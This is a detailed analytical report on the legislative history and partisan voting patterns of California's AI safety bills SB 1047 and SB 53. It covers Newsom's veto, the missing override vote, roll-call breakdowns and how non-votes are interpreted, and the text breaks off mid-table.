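The day after the Assembly vote, Nancy Pelosi called the bill "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed", according to KQED. She argued that California, as the birthplace of AI, had a responsibility to get the law right. Politico had reported that she might have another motive, because Wiener could one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi denied that her position had anything to do with elections.

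London Breed, San Francisco's mayor, objected more mildly. In an open letter, she asked for more work with industry, government and community groups before any legislation, and warned against unnecessary bureaucracy. Eight California Democrats in the House signed the separate letter of 15 August, including Eshoo, Cárdenas, and Silicon Valley's Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna.

These politicians may have been protecting an industry their voters depend on, but that can't be the whole explanation, because most Assembly members from the same places voted aye, including both of San Francisco's, Haney and Ting. Members of Congress may also have preferred a federal law, which they would have helped write. According to Fortune's *California governor Newsom veto AI safety bill* (2024), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, argued to Newsom that regulation should be left to the federal government and that the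 bill might drive companies out of the state.

Leading Democrats opposed SB 1047, but a supporter recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story* that Silicon Valley critics tried to cast it as the work of "nanny-state Democrats" who wanted to crush progress. He valued Elon Musk's endorsement because nobody could describe Musk that way. This is one side's account of the other's tactics, but it suggests that people were fighting over whether the bill would be seen as a Democratic project.

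Voters seem to have been friendlier to the bill than these politicians. Fortune cites a September 2024 YouGov poll in which nearly 80 percent of voters nationally supported it. Few voters could have known the details of a California bill, so the figure probably reflects their general attitude to AI safety rules more than their view of SB 1047.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom had avoided taking a side while the bill was in the Legislature. When asked about it in May 2024, he said lawmakers had to respond to calls for regulation without overdoing it, according to KQED's *How California lawmakers AI bills could set a new code of conduct*.

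Newsom's main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), issued on 29 September, was that the bill chose which models to regulate by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them. He wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

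Although Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve or that California had no role in regulating AI's potential risks to national security. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public.

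Newsom's objection to a size threshold is hard to reconcile with his signing SB 53 a year later, since that bill has the same computing threshold as SB 1047. He may have accepted the threshold in SB 53 because the duties attached to it were lighter. If so, the strictness of the duties mattered more to him than the threshold did.

### How Wiener and the bill's supporters replied

In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener said Newsom's criticisms contradicted each other. He said Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and called the risks urgent while urging caution. This reply is only partly fair, because a law can be too strict about harmless uses of large models and still miss dangerous small models, as Newsom claimed this bill did.

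Wiener complained about the timing, saying he would have welcomed the governor's input while the bill could still be changed. He also called it absurd to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, because leading AI researchers had helped write it. Without the bill, he said, companies building extremely powerful systems faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers, only unenforceable voluntary commitments.

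Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another co-sponsor, blamed the power of a rich industry that wanted to avoid regulation. Transformer's commentary *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* made the same accusation.

Newsom's record gives this view some support but doesn't prove it. Lorena Gonzalez, leader of the California Labor Federation, told the Los Angeles Times that Newsom thinks even smart regulation slows the industry down, and that his favourite word is "innovation" (*Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, 2024). In his veto message, Newsom noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he also mentioned that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI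 risks in the previous 30 days, and a governor who simply did what the industry wanted would probably have signed fewer.

People in the industry also disagreed about the veto. KQED quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who called the final bill imperfect but "a promising first step". Newsom, Wiener and most of the bill's prominent political critics were Democrats, so neither side was defending its party.

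### Why no override vote followed

The veto sent the bill back to the Senate, where it had started, and the Senate never voted on it again. The last entry in FastDemocracy's (2024) history of the bill is "Consideration of Governor's veto pending".

The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) shows that the Assembly was already in its final recess on 20 September, nine days before the veto. The state constitution bars legislators from passing most bills after 31 August in an even-numbered year, but it exempts vetoed bills. Legislative leaders could therefore have called members back to vote on an override, but they did not. An override would have been the first since about 1980. The session then expired, and a new Legislature met in December.

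The table sets the August votes against the two-thirds needed for an override.

| | Ayes in August 2024 | Ayes needed to override | Difference | Democratic ayes | Democratic members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 48 | 54 | 6 short | 46 | 62 |
| Senate | 30 | 27 | 3 more than needed | 29 | 31 |

Republicans could not have blocked a veto override if Democrats had voted together. In the Senate, Democrats cast enough ayes for an override without Wilk's. In the Assembly, supporters were six votes short and could have found them among the nine Democrats with no recorded vote, without changing any no votes. Without Mathis and Waldron, supporters would have needed eight of those nine.

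These sums show only what was possible. Democrats took little political risk by voting for the bill in August, because Newsom had not yet decided whether to sign it. Voting to override his veto would have meant publicly defying a governor of their own party, who had two more years to sign or veto their other bills. Some of the 46 Assembly Democrats and 29 Democratic senators who voted for SB 1047 might not have voted to override.

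## How did each party vote on SB 53?

In May 2025, all ten Republican senators voted for SB 53, but that version did not yet require developers to publish safety frameworks or report incidents. When the Assembly voted on the bill in September, no Democrat voted against it and 4 of the 20 Republicans voted for it. The Senate accepted the final text the next day, almost certainly on party lines.

The figures below run in the order aye, no, no recorded vote.

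| Date in 2025 | Vote | Text | Total | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Senate Governmental Organization | Spring | 13–0–2 | 10 ayes | 3 ayes |
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary | Spring | 13–0–0 | 11–0–0 | 2–0–0 |
| 21 April | Senate Appropriations, to place on suspense file | Spring | 6–0–1 | – | – |
| 23 May | Senate Appropriations | Spring | 6–0–1 | 5–0–0 | 1–0–1 |
| 28 May | Senate third reading | Spring | 37–0–3 | 27–0–3 | 10–0–0 |
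| 1 July | Assembly Judiciary | Spring | 12–0–0 | 9–0–0* | 3–0–0* |
| 16 July | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | July | 9–0–6 | – | – |
| 29 August | Assembly Appropriations | July | 11–1–3 | 11–0–0* | 0–1–3* |
| 11 September | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | September | Approved | – | – |
| 12 September | Assembly third reading | September | 59–7–14 | 55–0–5 | 4–7–9 |
| 13 September | Senate concurrence | September | 29–8–3 | 29–0–1* | 0–8–2* |

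*Inferred from votes on other bills, as explained below. A dash marks an unknown figure.

Most of the vote totals up to 29 August come from the California Senate's *Senate Weekly History* (2025), the official record of each bill's steps. The concurrence total comes from the California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025). The California State Assembly's Journal lists the members who voted on the Assembly floor, and a staff analysis from the California Legislature (2025) lists the senators who voted on the Senate floor in May and in the Judiciary and Appropriations committees. The names for the Senate Governmental Organization Committee come from FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). That page does not label the vote, but the only other 13–0 vote was in Senate Judiciary, where different senators voted.

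These records do not list party affiliations, so the senators' parties come from generally published information. In the Assembly, the same 20 members voted no on several procedural motions on 12 September. These members match the Republican caucus.

The Senate's history gives only ayes and noes for the Assembly committees. The missing votes in the table are this report's own count, based on the number of members who voted on other bills, which was 12 in Judiciary and 15 in each of the other two committees. The Assembly Appropriations Committee also placed SB 53 on its suspense file on 20 August, but the history gives no tally for that action.

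### Which text legislators voted on

Legislators amended SB 53 seven times, on 27 February, 27 March, 23 May, 8 July, 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. Before the most important change, on 8 July, the bill protected whistleblowers at AI developers and planned the public computing cluster CalCompute. In July, Wiener added a requirement for large developers to publish detailed safety and security protocols, according to *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. The protocols had to describe how a company tested its models, assessed their risks and planned to reduce them.

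The September text still centred on published safety protocols, according to *Senate Third Reading* (2025), a California Legislature analysis for the Assembly floor.

Legislators cast 81 ayes and no noes in the five votes on the merits of the spring text. After the bill was rewritten, they cast 108 ayes and 16 noes in the four votes with known totals (author's arithmetic).

The Assembly's committee votes before and after the rewrite show the change starting. On 1 July, the Judiciary Committee approved the spring version of SB 53 12–0. The same day, it split 9–3 on SB 52, a housing bill. If the committee had 12 members, all of them voted for SB 53, including the three who opposed SB 52, who were probably its Republicans.

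Fifteen days later, the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee approved the new text, again unanimously, by 9 to 0. Fourteen of its members voted on SB 52 that day, so at least five recorded no vote on SB 53. The totals do not show which party those members belonged to. The drop in participation fits a bill that had become more controversial, though a different committee might also have reacted differently to the spring text.

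SB 53 received its first recorded no vote on 29 August, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved it 11–1 and amended it again. Two days earlier, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that Wiener was negotiating with the bill's opponents in the technology industry. On 29 August the committee also voted 11–4 on SB 59, a Wiener bill on changes of name and gender, which suggests that the committee had 11 Democrats and 4 Republicans, as in 2024. The most likely split on SB 53 is therefore 11 Democrats in favor, one Republican against and three Republicans with no recorded vote. A Republican could have voted aye only if at least one Democrat did not.

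### The Senate vote in May

The Senate voted 37–0 for SB 53 on 28 May, but the text lacked the main duties on developers, so the vote is weak evidence of support for regulating frontier models. All ten Republicans and 90 percent of Democrats voted aye, which makes the party gap minus 10 points among all senators and zero among those who voted. The three senators without a recorded vote, Sabrina Cervantes, Monique Limón and Eloise Gómez Reyes, were Democrats.

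SB 53 attracted little controversy that spring. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in April and recommended it for the consent calendar, a list of uncontroversial bills that a chamber can pass without debate, but the bill went to the suspense file instead.

The May vote on SB 53 helps explain Republican opposition to SB 1047. SB 1047 also included whistleblower protections and CalCompute, yet eight of the nine Republican senators voted against it in August 2024. Nine months later, every Republican senator voted for SB 53, which then centered on those two provisions. Republicans probably objected to something else in SB 1047, such as its duties on developers, its cost or the enforcement powers it gave the Attorney General.

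The Senate's 37–0 vote on SB 53 took place before the bill's text changed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the 11 September hearing, covers the text of 5 September but prints "SENATE VOTE: 37-0" at the top. That is the normal format for such an analysis, but a reader could easily take it to mean that Republican senators had approved the new rules, which they had not yet voted on.

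### The Assembly vote of 12 September

The Assembly took up SB 53 between 10:11 p.m. and midnight on the last scheduled night of the session. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who chaired the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, presented it. The final vote was 59 to 7, with 14 members not voting.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Aye | 55 members | 4: Dixon, Jeff Gonzalez, Johnson, Sanchez |
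| No | None | 7: DeMaio, Ellis, Hadwick, Hoover, Macedo, Tangipa, Wallis |
| No recorded vote | 5: Bains, Gabriel, Jackson, McKinnor, Ramos | 9: Alanis, Castillo, Chen, Davies, Flora, Gallagher, Lackey, Patterson, Ta |

Among all members, 91.7 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans voted aye, a gap of 71.7 points. Among members who voted, 100 percent of Democrats and 36.4 percent of Republicans voted aye, a gap of 63.6 points. Only 11 Republicans voted, so one of them switching sides would change the second gap by about 9 points.

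*California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, an article from the law firm Fisher Phillips, gives the vote as 45–7. So does the California Legislature's analysis for the concurrence vote, which notes that the roll call was not yet available. The figure is probably the total when the roll closed, before some members added their votes.

If so, members added 14 ayes and no noes after SB 53 had passed. They had also added 14 votes on SB 1047 the year before, but seven of those were noes, six of them from Democrats.

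SB 53 did not need Republican votes to pass. Only four Republicans voted for it at all, so at least 41 of the ayes in the 45–7 vote came from Democrats, and passage required 41.

Nobody in the Assembly objected when Democratic leaders asked for consent to take up SB 53 out of its normal order. Earlier that day, the Republican Heath Flora had refused such consent for two budget bills, which forced a 55–20 vote along party lines. But the request for SB 53 also covered two less divisive bills, on gambling and land use, so Republicans may have agreed for the sake of those.

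### The four Republicans who voted aye

Republicans Diane Dixon, Jeff Gonzalez, Natasha Johnson and Kate Sanchez were the only Assembly members to cross party lines. Seven other Republicans voted the opposite way, and nine recorded no vote. No reason was found for any of the four crossover votes, and the Assembly Journal prints only votes, not speeches.

The Republicans who sided with Democrats on SB 53 were mostly not the ones who did so on other bills. On at least four other bills that day, four or more Republicans voted aye but more voted no. Those bills were SB 294, SB 703 and SB 809, on employment, and SB 787, on energy.

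| Member | SB 53 | Ayes on the four other bills | Noes | No recorded vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon | Aye | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Johnson | Aye | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Sanchez | Aye | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Jeff Gonzalez | Aye | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Wallis | No | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Alanis | No recorded vote | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Chen | No recorded vote | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Davies | No recorded vote | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Among the Republicans who voted for SB 53, only Jeff Gonzalez looks like someone who often votes with Democrats. Dixon, Johnson and Sanchez did not vote aye on any of the four other bills, while Juan Alanis, Phillip Chen and Laurie Davies voted aye on all four but did not vote for SB 53. Four bills are a small sample, and three concern employment, where business groups often influence Republican votes. Still, the votes suggest that Republicans judged SB 53 differently from those bills, and that a general willingness to work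 with Democrats does not explain who supported it.

### The Senate vote of 13 September

The Senate accepted the final text 29 to 8, with three senators not voting. The California Senate's summary does not name the senators, so the party split has to come from other evidence.

The Senate seems to have divided by party on SB 53, with 29 Democrats voting for it and 8 Republicans against. The best evidence is how the Senate voted on other bills the same day. At least five others also passed 29–8, including SB 42, on public financing of election campaigns, and SB 63, on funding for public transit in the San Francisco Bay Area. All 20 Republicans in the Assembly had voted against both. Several uncontroversial bills, including SB 11, another bill on AI, passed the Senate 37–0, which suggests that 37 senators were voting for much of the session.

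On that reading, no senator crossed party lines. The gap between the parties was 100 points among senators who voted and 96.7 points among all senators, because one Democrat did not vote. If one Republican did vote aye, then only 28 Democrats did, and the gap among all senators would be 83.3 points (author's calculations). That would still be far from the minus 10 points recorded in May.

Eight senators voted no in September, and only three in the whole Senate had not voted aye in May, so at least five switched from aye to no. If all eight were Republicans, all eight switched within four months.

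The July rewrite is the most likely reason Republican senators opposed SB 53 in September, because it turned a bill about whistleblowers and public computing into one that regulated large AI companies. End-of-session party strategy may also have mattered. But most Republican senators had opposed SB 1047 a year earlier, so their vote on SB 53 looks more like a return to that position than a new objection.

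### The governor's working group

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to advise on regulation. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, according to a press release from Wiener's office. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. It recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify", but did not endorse a particular bill. MultiState notes the report's strong emphasis on transparency and suggests that it may have encouraged Wiener to expand SB 53 three weeks later.

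The group drew on empirical research, historical case studies and modelling, which answered Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. The committee called the bill narrower than SB 1047, with a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency.

This could explain why Democratic opposition disappeared. A Democrat who had worried about SB 1047's strictness, or about defying the governor, had less reason to oppose a milder bill based on advice from the governor's experts. But we found no statement from a Democrat linking the report to a vote on SB 53. The bill became milder at the same time as it gained this backing, so we cannot tell from the votes which mattered more.

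### Where the companies and trade groups stood

The technology industry was divided over SB 53. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill* reported that at least part of the industry supported the bill.

This paragraph gives positions as they were widely reported at the time. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, four days before the Assembly vote. OpenAI did not endorse it, and in August had asked Newsom to treat companies that followed certain federal or European safety arrangements as complying with California's rules. Meta did not endorse the bill while it was before the Legislature, but called it a positive step after Newsom signed it. The trade groups Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress opposed it.

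Anthropic's endorsement gave legislators a way to support the bill without seeming hostile to the AI industry. But it came after the bill was rewritten and only days before the final votes, and we found no member who cited it as a reason. It also can't explain the party split, since Democrats and Republicans could each cite a company that agreed with them.

### The fight in Congress over state AI laws

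While SB 53 moved through the Legislature, Congress was debating a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, which the U.S. House of Representatives had already approved. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported a pause on state laws, and the moratorium was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. The U.S. Senate removed it from the tax bill on 1 July, the same day the Assembly Judiciary Committee approved SB 53.

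Before the 99–1 vote, a handful of Republicans opposed the moratorium, arguing that it would let realistic deepfake videos spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights, according to The Markup. The party had been less united than the final total suggests, since the moratorium had wide support among Republican allies in Silicon Valley and the White House until shortly before the vote.

Congress was again discussing a federal moratorium by the time California legislators sent SB 53 and ten other AI-related bills to Newsom, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025).

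The White House wanted fewer state rules, which gave California Republicans a reason to vote no, but other Republicans defended states' rights, which gave them a reason to vote aye. None of the 11 Assembly Republicans who voted aye or no is known to have mentioned the moratorium, so it can't be assumed to explain their votes.

### The final votes of 2024 and 2025

| | SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
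|---|---|---|
| **Assembly total** | 48–16–15 | 59–7–14 |
| Democrats | 46–7–9 | 55–0–5 |
| Republicans | 2–9–6 | 4–7–9 |
| Gap, all members | 62.4 points | 71.7 points |
| Gap, those who voted | 68.6 points | 63.6 points |
| **Senate total** | 30–9–1 | 29–8–3 |
| Democrats | 29–1–1 | 29–0–1* |
| Republicans | 1–8–0 | 0–8–2* |
| Gap, all members | 82.4 points | 96.7 points* |
| Gap, those who voted | 85.6 points | 100 points* |

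*Inferred party split.

In the Assembly, both parties supported SB 53 at a higher rate than SB 1047. The gap between the parties widened by 9 points among all members, because Democratic support rose more than Republican support. But it narrowed by 5 points among those who voted, because Republican support doubled from 18.2% to 36.4%, with only two more ayes and two fewer noes.

The Rice index shows that Democrats were more united on SB 53 than on SB 1047, and Republicans less so. In the Assembly, the Democratic score rose from 0.74 in 2024 to 1 in 2025, while the Republican score fell from 0.64 to 0.27, even though few Republicans voted aye on SB 53.

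The party gap in the Senate widened from 2024 to 2025 by both measures, but the change amounts to only a few votes. In 2024, one Democrat and one Republican crossed party lines. If they had voted with their parties, the gap among all members would have been 96.8 points, almost the same as the 2025 estimate.

Across both chambers, 4 of 30 Republicans (13.3 percent) voted for SB 53, compared with 11.5 percent for SB 1047. The share voting no changed more, falling from 65.4 to 50 percent, and the share without a recorded vote rose from 23.1 to 36.7 percent (author's calculations, using the inferred Senate split for 2025).

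## What does it mean when a legislator does not vote?

In the California Legislature, not voting is a common way to oppose a bill without voting no. Of the 15 Assembly members with no recorded vote on SB 1047, two were on sick leave, and the other 13 voted on other bills immediately before and after it. The party gap in the Assembly stays above 60 points on both bills however missing votes are counted, but whether it grew or shrank between 2024 and 2025 depends on the counting method.

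### How rarely Democrats vote no

The best evidence on how often legislators do not vote comes from Digital Democracy, a database of votes, video and transcripts run by the news organisation CalMatters. In April 2024, CalMatters used it to examine more than a million votes that sitting legislators had cast since 2017, in committee and on the floor (CalMatters, 2024). The analysis covered bills but not routine resolutions, and took its data from the Legislature's tracking site. On average, Democrats voted "no" less than 1 percent of the time, and Republicans 21 percent. Democrats had no recorded vote about 4.5 percent of the time, and Republicans about 12 percent.

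The table applies those averages to the Assembly's votes on SB 1047 and SB 53 (author's arithmetic).

| | Noes expected | Actual noes | Missing votes expected | Actual missing votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, Democrats | Fewer than 1 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| SB 1047, Republicans | 4 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| SB 53, Democrats | Fewer than 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| SB 53, Republicans | 4 | 7 | 2 | 9 |

Most bills are uncontroversial, so any disputed bill would probably exceed these averages. Still, seven Democrats voting no on a Democrat's bill is a lot in a chamber where many Democrats almost never vote no. Jesse Gabriel, for example, had cast nine noes and more than 12,000 ayes since 2018.

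Democrats still seem to avoid voting "no" by not voting. In newer LAist figures, probably for 2025, the average Democrat cast fewer than nine "no" votes in about 2,200 opportunities and missed close to 100 votes.

Missing votes also kill bills. At least 15 died this way in 2023, and CalMatters (October 2024) put the total for the two-year session at 45. A Digital Democracy analysis reprinted in the Santa Barbara Independent found 25 bills, 23 of them by Republicans, that failed over two years because legislators voted against them. If the two counts don't overlap, missing votes killed nearly twice as many bills as votes against them did.

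### Why legislators stay silent

Bill Essayli, a Republican who had no recorded vote on SB 1047, told CalMatters in April 2024 that "not voting is a polite 'no.'" He said he voted no only on bills he strongly opposed, and that Democrats punished members of either party who voted no. He gave the example of Jasmeet Bains, a Democrat who briefly lost a committee assignment in 2023 after casting her party's only vote against a bill Governor Newsom wanted.

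Other members say they don't vote because they haven't made up their minds. Bill Dodd, a Democratic senator, declined to vote on a bill about utilities' lobbying costs and told CalMatters (2024) that he was waiting for answers about its effect on fire prevention grants. James Gallagher, then the Assembly's Republican leader, said Democrats left his party out of negotiations. Republicans might therefore agree with a bill's aim but be uncomfortable voting for wording they couldn't change. Gallagher had no recorded vote on SB 1047.

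Legislators may also have less flattering reasons for not voting. Thad Kousser, a political scientist and former legislative staffer, told KPBS (2024) that politicians think a missing vote is harder to use against them in a campaign ad. He considers that shortsighted. Mike Gatto, a former Democratic Assembly member, said some colleagues withheld votes to make a bill's author offer them something, and that others later claimed to have been in the bathroom.

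Wiener himself used this tactic in 2023, when he and three other Democrats on the Senate Public Safety Committee killed a bill on fentanyl dealing by staying silent during the roll call. The bill had 22 co-sponsors from both parties. Its author, Democrat Tom Umberg, later said in CBS News' *Using new AI, grieving moms discover California lawmakers killed popular fentanyl bill* that silence can be a polite no or a way to kill a bill without going on record. He thought the system should probably change.

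Corey Jackson, a Democrat, also wants clear votes. In October 2024 he told CalMatters that legislators leave hard problems unsolved because "we're afraid to make people upset". Six weeks earlier, he had no recorded vote on SB 1047, although he was in the Capitol that day. He also had no recorded vote on SB 53 a year later.

### The missing votes on SB 1047

Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega, both Democrats, were on leave for illness on 28 August 2024. CalMatters reports that Ortega was recovering from gallbladder surgery and that Cervantes fell ill after attending the Democratic National Convention. Neither absence is evidence of a position on SB 1047, which Ortega had voted for in committee in June.

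The other 13 were at work, and all of them voted on the two bills before SB 1047 and the three bills after it. According to the Assembly's Journal, the chamber dealt with SB 1047 between 3:33 and 3:48 p.m. Seventy-seven members voted on the housing bill immediately before it, 64 on SB 1047, and 77 on the product safety bill that followed.

Members can add votes later the same day, so some of the 13 may have been out of the room and added their votes on the neighbouring bills afterwards. If so, they could have asked to add one on SB 1047 too, as 14 of their colleagues did.

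A member who leaves the chamber usually misses several votes in a row. Phillip Chen, a Republican, did not vote on five consecutive bills just after 3 p.m., including one that all 76 other members present supported, so he had probably stepped out. He later voted on the four bills immediately before SB 1047.

Stephanie Nguyen, a Democrat, has no recorded vote on SB 1047. She was presiding over the Assembly at the time, but that doesn't explain the missing vote, because she has a recorded vote on each of the nine other bills that came to a vote while she presided earlier that afternoon.

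The next table shows how the 13 voted on ten other bills that drew more than ten noes that day (author's count). They are SB 227, SB 299, SB 707, SB 1072, SB 1193, SB 1216 and SB 1337, and Assembly Bills (ABs) 660, 1840 and 1877.

| Member | Party | Ayes | Noes | No recorded vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boerner | Democrat | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Wendy Carrillo | Democrat | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Jackson | Democrat | 10 | 0 | 0 |
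| Nguyen | Democrat | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Quirk-Silva | Democrat | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rodriguez | Democrat | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Villapudua | Democrat | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Chen | Republican | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Megan Dahle | Republican | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Essayli | Republican | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Flora | Republican | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Gallagher | Republican | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Lackey | Republican | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Five of the seven Democrats who did not vote on SB 1047 voted for all ten bills, so they were willing to support Democratic bills that most Republicans opposed. For these five, not voting on SB 1047 looks like a decision not to support it. The evidence is weaker for Freddie Rodriguez and Carlos Villapudua, who also missed other disputed votes.

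The Republicans' missing votes are harder to interpret. Essayli and Gallagher voted no on all ten bills but cast no vote on SB 1047. By Essayli's own account, that would be a polite no, while Gallagher's explanation allows for some sympathy with the bill's aims. But both men were describing their general habits, months before the vote. Both also often didn't vote. Essayli had no recorded vote 23 percent of the time, the highest rate in the Legislature, and Gallagher had 1,708 missing votes to 3,236 noes. The ten bills were also chosen for having many noes, which makes Republicans look especially willing to vote no.

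### The missing votes on SB 53

Every member of the California State Assembly attended at least part of the session of 12 September 2025. The Assembly's Journal shows that all 80 members voted on a bill about armories that afternoon, and on bills about tenancy and pupil literacy shortly before 2:31 the next morning. These votes took place hours before or after the late-evening vote on SB 53, so they are weaker evidence that members were present for it than the votes around SB 1047 are for that bill.

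Thirteen of the 14 members with no vote on SB 53 did vote soon after midnight on AB 1098, an education bill that nobody opposed. The exception was Tina McKinnor, a Democrat. In the next few hours, she also had no recorded vote on five bills in a row, starting with AB 808 and ending with AB 1143. Every other member voted for those two bills. McKinnor did vote on the bills just before and just after the five she missed.

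McKinnor probably supported SB 53, and her missing floor vote more likely reflects an absence than opposition. She voted for the same text in committee the day before, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025). The committee approved the bill 12 to 1, with ayes from all 11 Democrats and the Republican Diane Dixon.

We found no similar evidence for the other four Democrats: Bains, Gabriel, Jackson and James Ramos. Gabriel has voted no so rarely that not voting may be his usual way of opposing a bill, but he could also have been out of the room.

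In the committee vote, Republican Alexandra Macedo voted no, while fellow Republicans Carl DeMaio and Joe Patterson did not vote. The next night DeMaio voted no on the same text, and Patterson again had no recorded vote. In 2024, the three Republicans who did not vote on SB 1047 in this committee, including Patterson, all voted no on the floor. None of these four moved from not voting to voting aye, which suggests that a Republican who did not vote usually opposed or doubted the bill.

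Patterson may have had another reason for not voting on SB 53. A few hours after that vote, he recused himself from AB 1043, a consumer protection bill, because of a potential conflict of interest, and the Journal printed his letter. No such letter about SB 53 was found.

### Counting the missing votes three ways

Analysts can ignore missing votes, count them all as noes, or count them as noes only when the member was present and leave absent members out of the total. The third method fits the evidence best, but it still treats undecided members as opponents.

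| Assembly | Democrats voting aye | Republicans voting aye | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047** | | | |
| Missing votes ignored | 86.8% | 18.2% | 68.6 points |
| All missing votes count as no | 74.2% | 11.8% | 62.4 points |
| Only silence by members present counts as no | 76.7% | 11.8% | 64.9 points |
| **SB 53** | | | |
| Missing votes ignored | 100% | 36.4% | 63.6 points |
| All missing votes count as no | 91.7% | 20.0% | 71.7 points |
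| Only silence by members present counts as no | 91.7% | 20.0% | 71.7 points |

The last row counts all 14 members who did not vote on SB 53 as present. If McKinnor was absent, Democratic support rises to 93.2 percent and the gap to 73.2 percentage points (author's calculations).

Under all three methods, Democrats supported both bills far more than Republicans did, and each party supported SB 53 at a higher rate than SB 1047. Even on the much less likely assumption that every Republican who did not vote favoured the bills and every Democrat who did not vote opposed them, Democratic support would be about 27 percentage points higher than Republican support on each bill.

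How the gap between the parties in the Assembly changed from SB 1047 to SB 53 depends on how missing votes are counted. The gap narrowed if they are ignored, but widened if they all count as noes. If they count as noes only for members who were present, it widened by 7 or 8 points, depending on how McKinnor is counted. The Assembly votes on the two bills are therefore poor evidence that the parties moved apart or closer together.

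How non-votes are counted matters less in the Senate, because few senators missed the final votes. It changes the gap between the parties by only about 3 points on each bill, if the inferred party split on SB 53 is right. The three senators who missed the SB 53 vote were probably absent, since only 37 senators seem to have been voting for much of that day.

Counting missing votes makes the biggest difference to the number of Democratic dissenters. Seven Assembly Democrats voted no on SB 1047, and another seven were present but did not vote. On SB 53, none voted no, and at most five were present but did not vote. Democratic dissent fell sharply by either count, but counting only the no votes leaves out half of the dissenters in 2024 and possibly all of them in 2025.

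## Which members changed position between the two bills?

Of the 55 Assembly members who held seats for both final votes, 17 have a different recorded position on SB 53 than on SB 1047. None changed to no. Five changed from no to aye: the Democrats Jacqui Irwin, Cottie Petrie-Norris and Avelino Valencia, and the Republicans Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez. Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat, almost certainly did the same. New members account for more than half of the rise in Democratic support in the Assembly, but none of the rise in Republican support.

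### Matching members across the two years

By the author's count, 87 legislators returned, 68 Democrats and 19 Republicans. Fifty-five stayed in the Assembly and 27 stayed in the Senate. The other five moved from the Assembly to the Senate: Democrats Tim Grayson, Eloise Gómez Reyes, Akilah Weber Pierson and Sabrina Cervantes, and Republican Megan Dahle. The comparison uses each member's last floor vote on each bill, which for these five means an Assembly vote in 2024 and a Senate vote in 2025.

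Matching members by surname alone would produce errors. Freddie Rodriguez did not vote on SB 1047, and Celeste and Michelle Rodriguez, both new members, voted for SB 53. The Garcia on the 2024 roll was Eduardo Garcia, and the one on the 2025 roll was Robert Garcia. In the Senate, Plural Policy, a legislative tracking site, lists Brian Dahle among the Republicans of the 2023–24 session and Megan Dahle on its 2025 list. Brian Dahle voted against SB 1047, while Megan Dahle was then in the Assembly and had no recorded vote on it.

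### Members who stayed in the Assembly

The tables count the members who were in the Assembly for both votes. Each row is a position on SB 1047, and each column is a position on SB 53.

| Democrats | SB 53: aye | SB 53: no | SB 53: no recorded vote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: aye | 31 | 0 | 3 | 34 |
| SB 1047: no | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| SB 1047: no recorded vote | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 38 | 0 | 5 | 43 |

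| Republicans | SB 53: aye | SB 53: no | SB 53: no recorded vote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: aye | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
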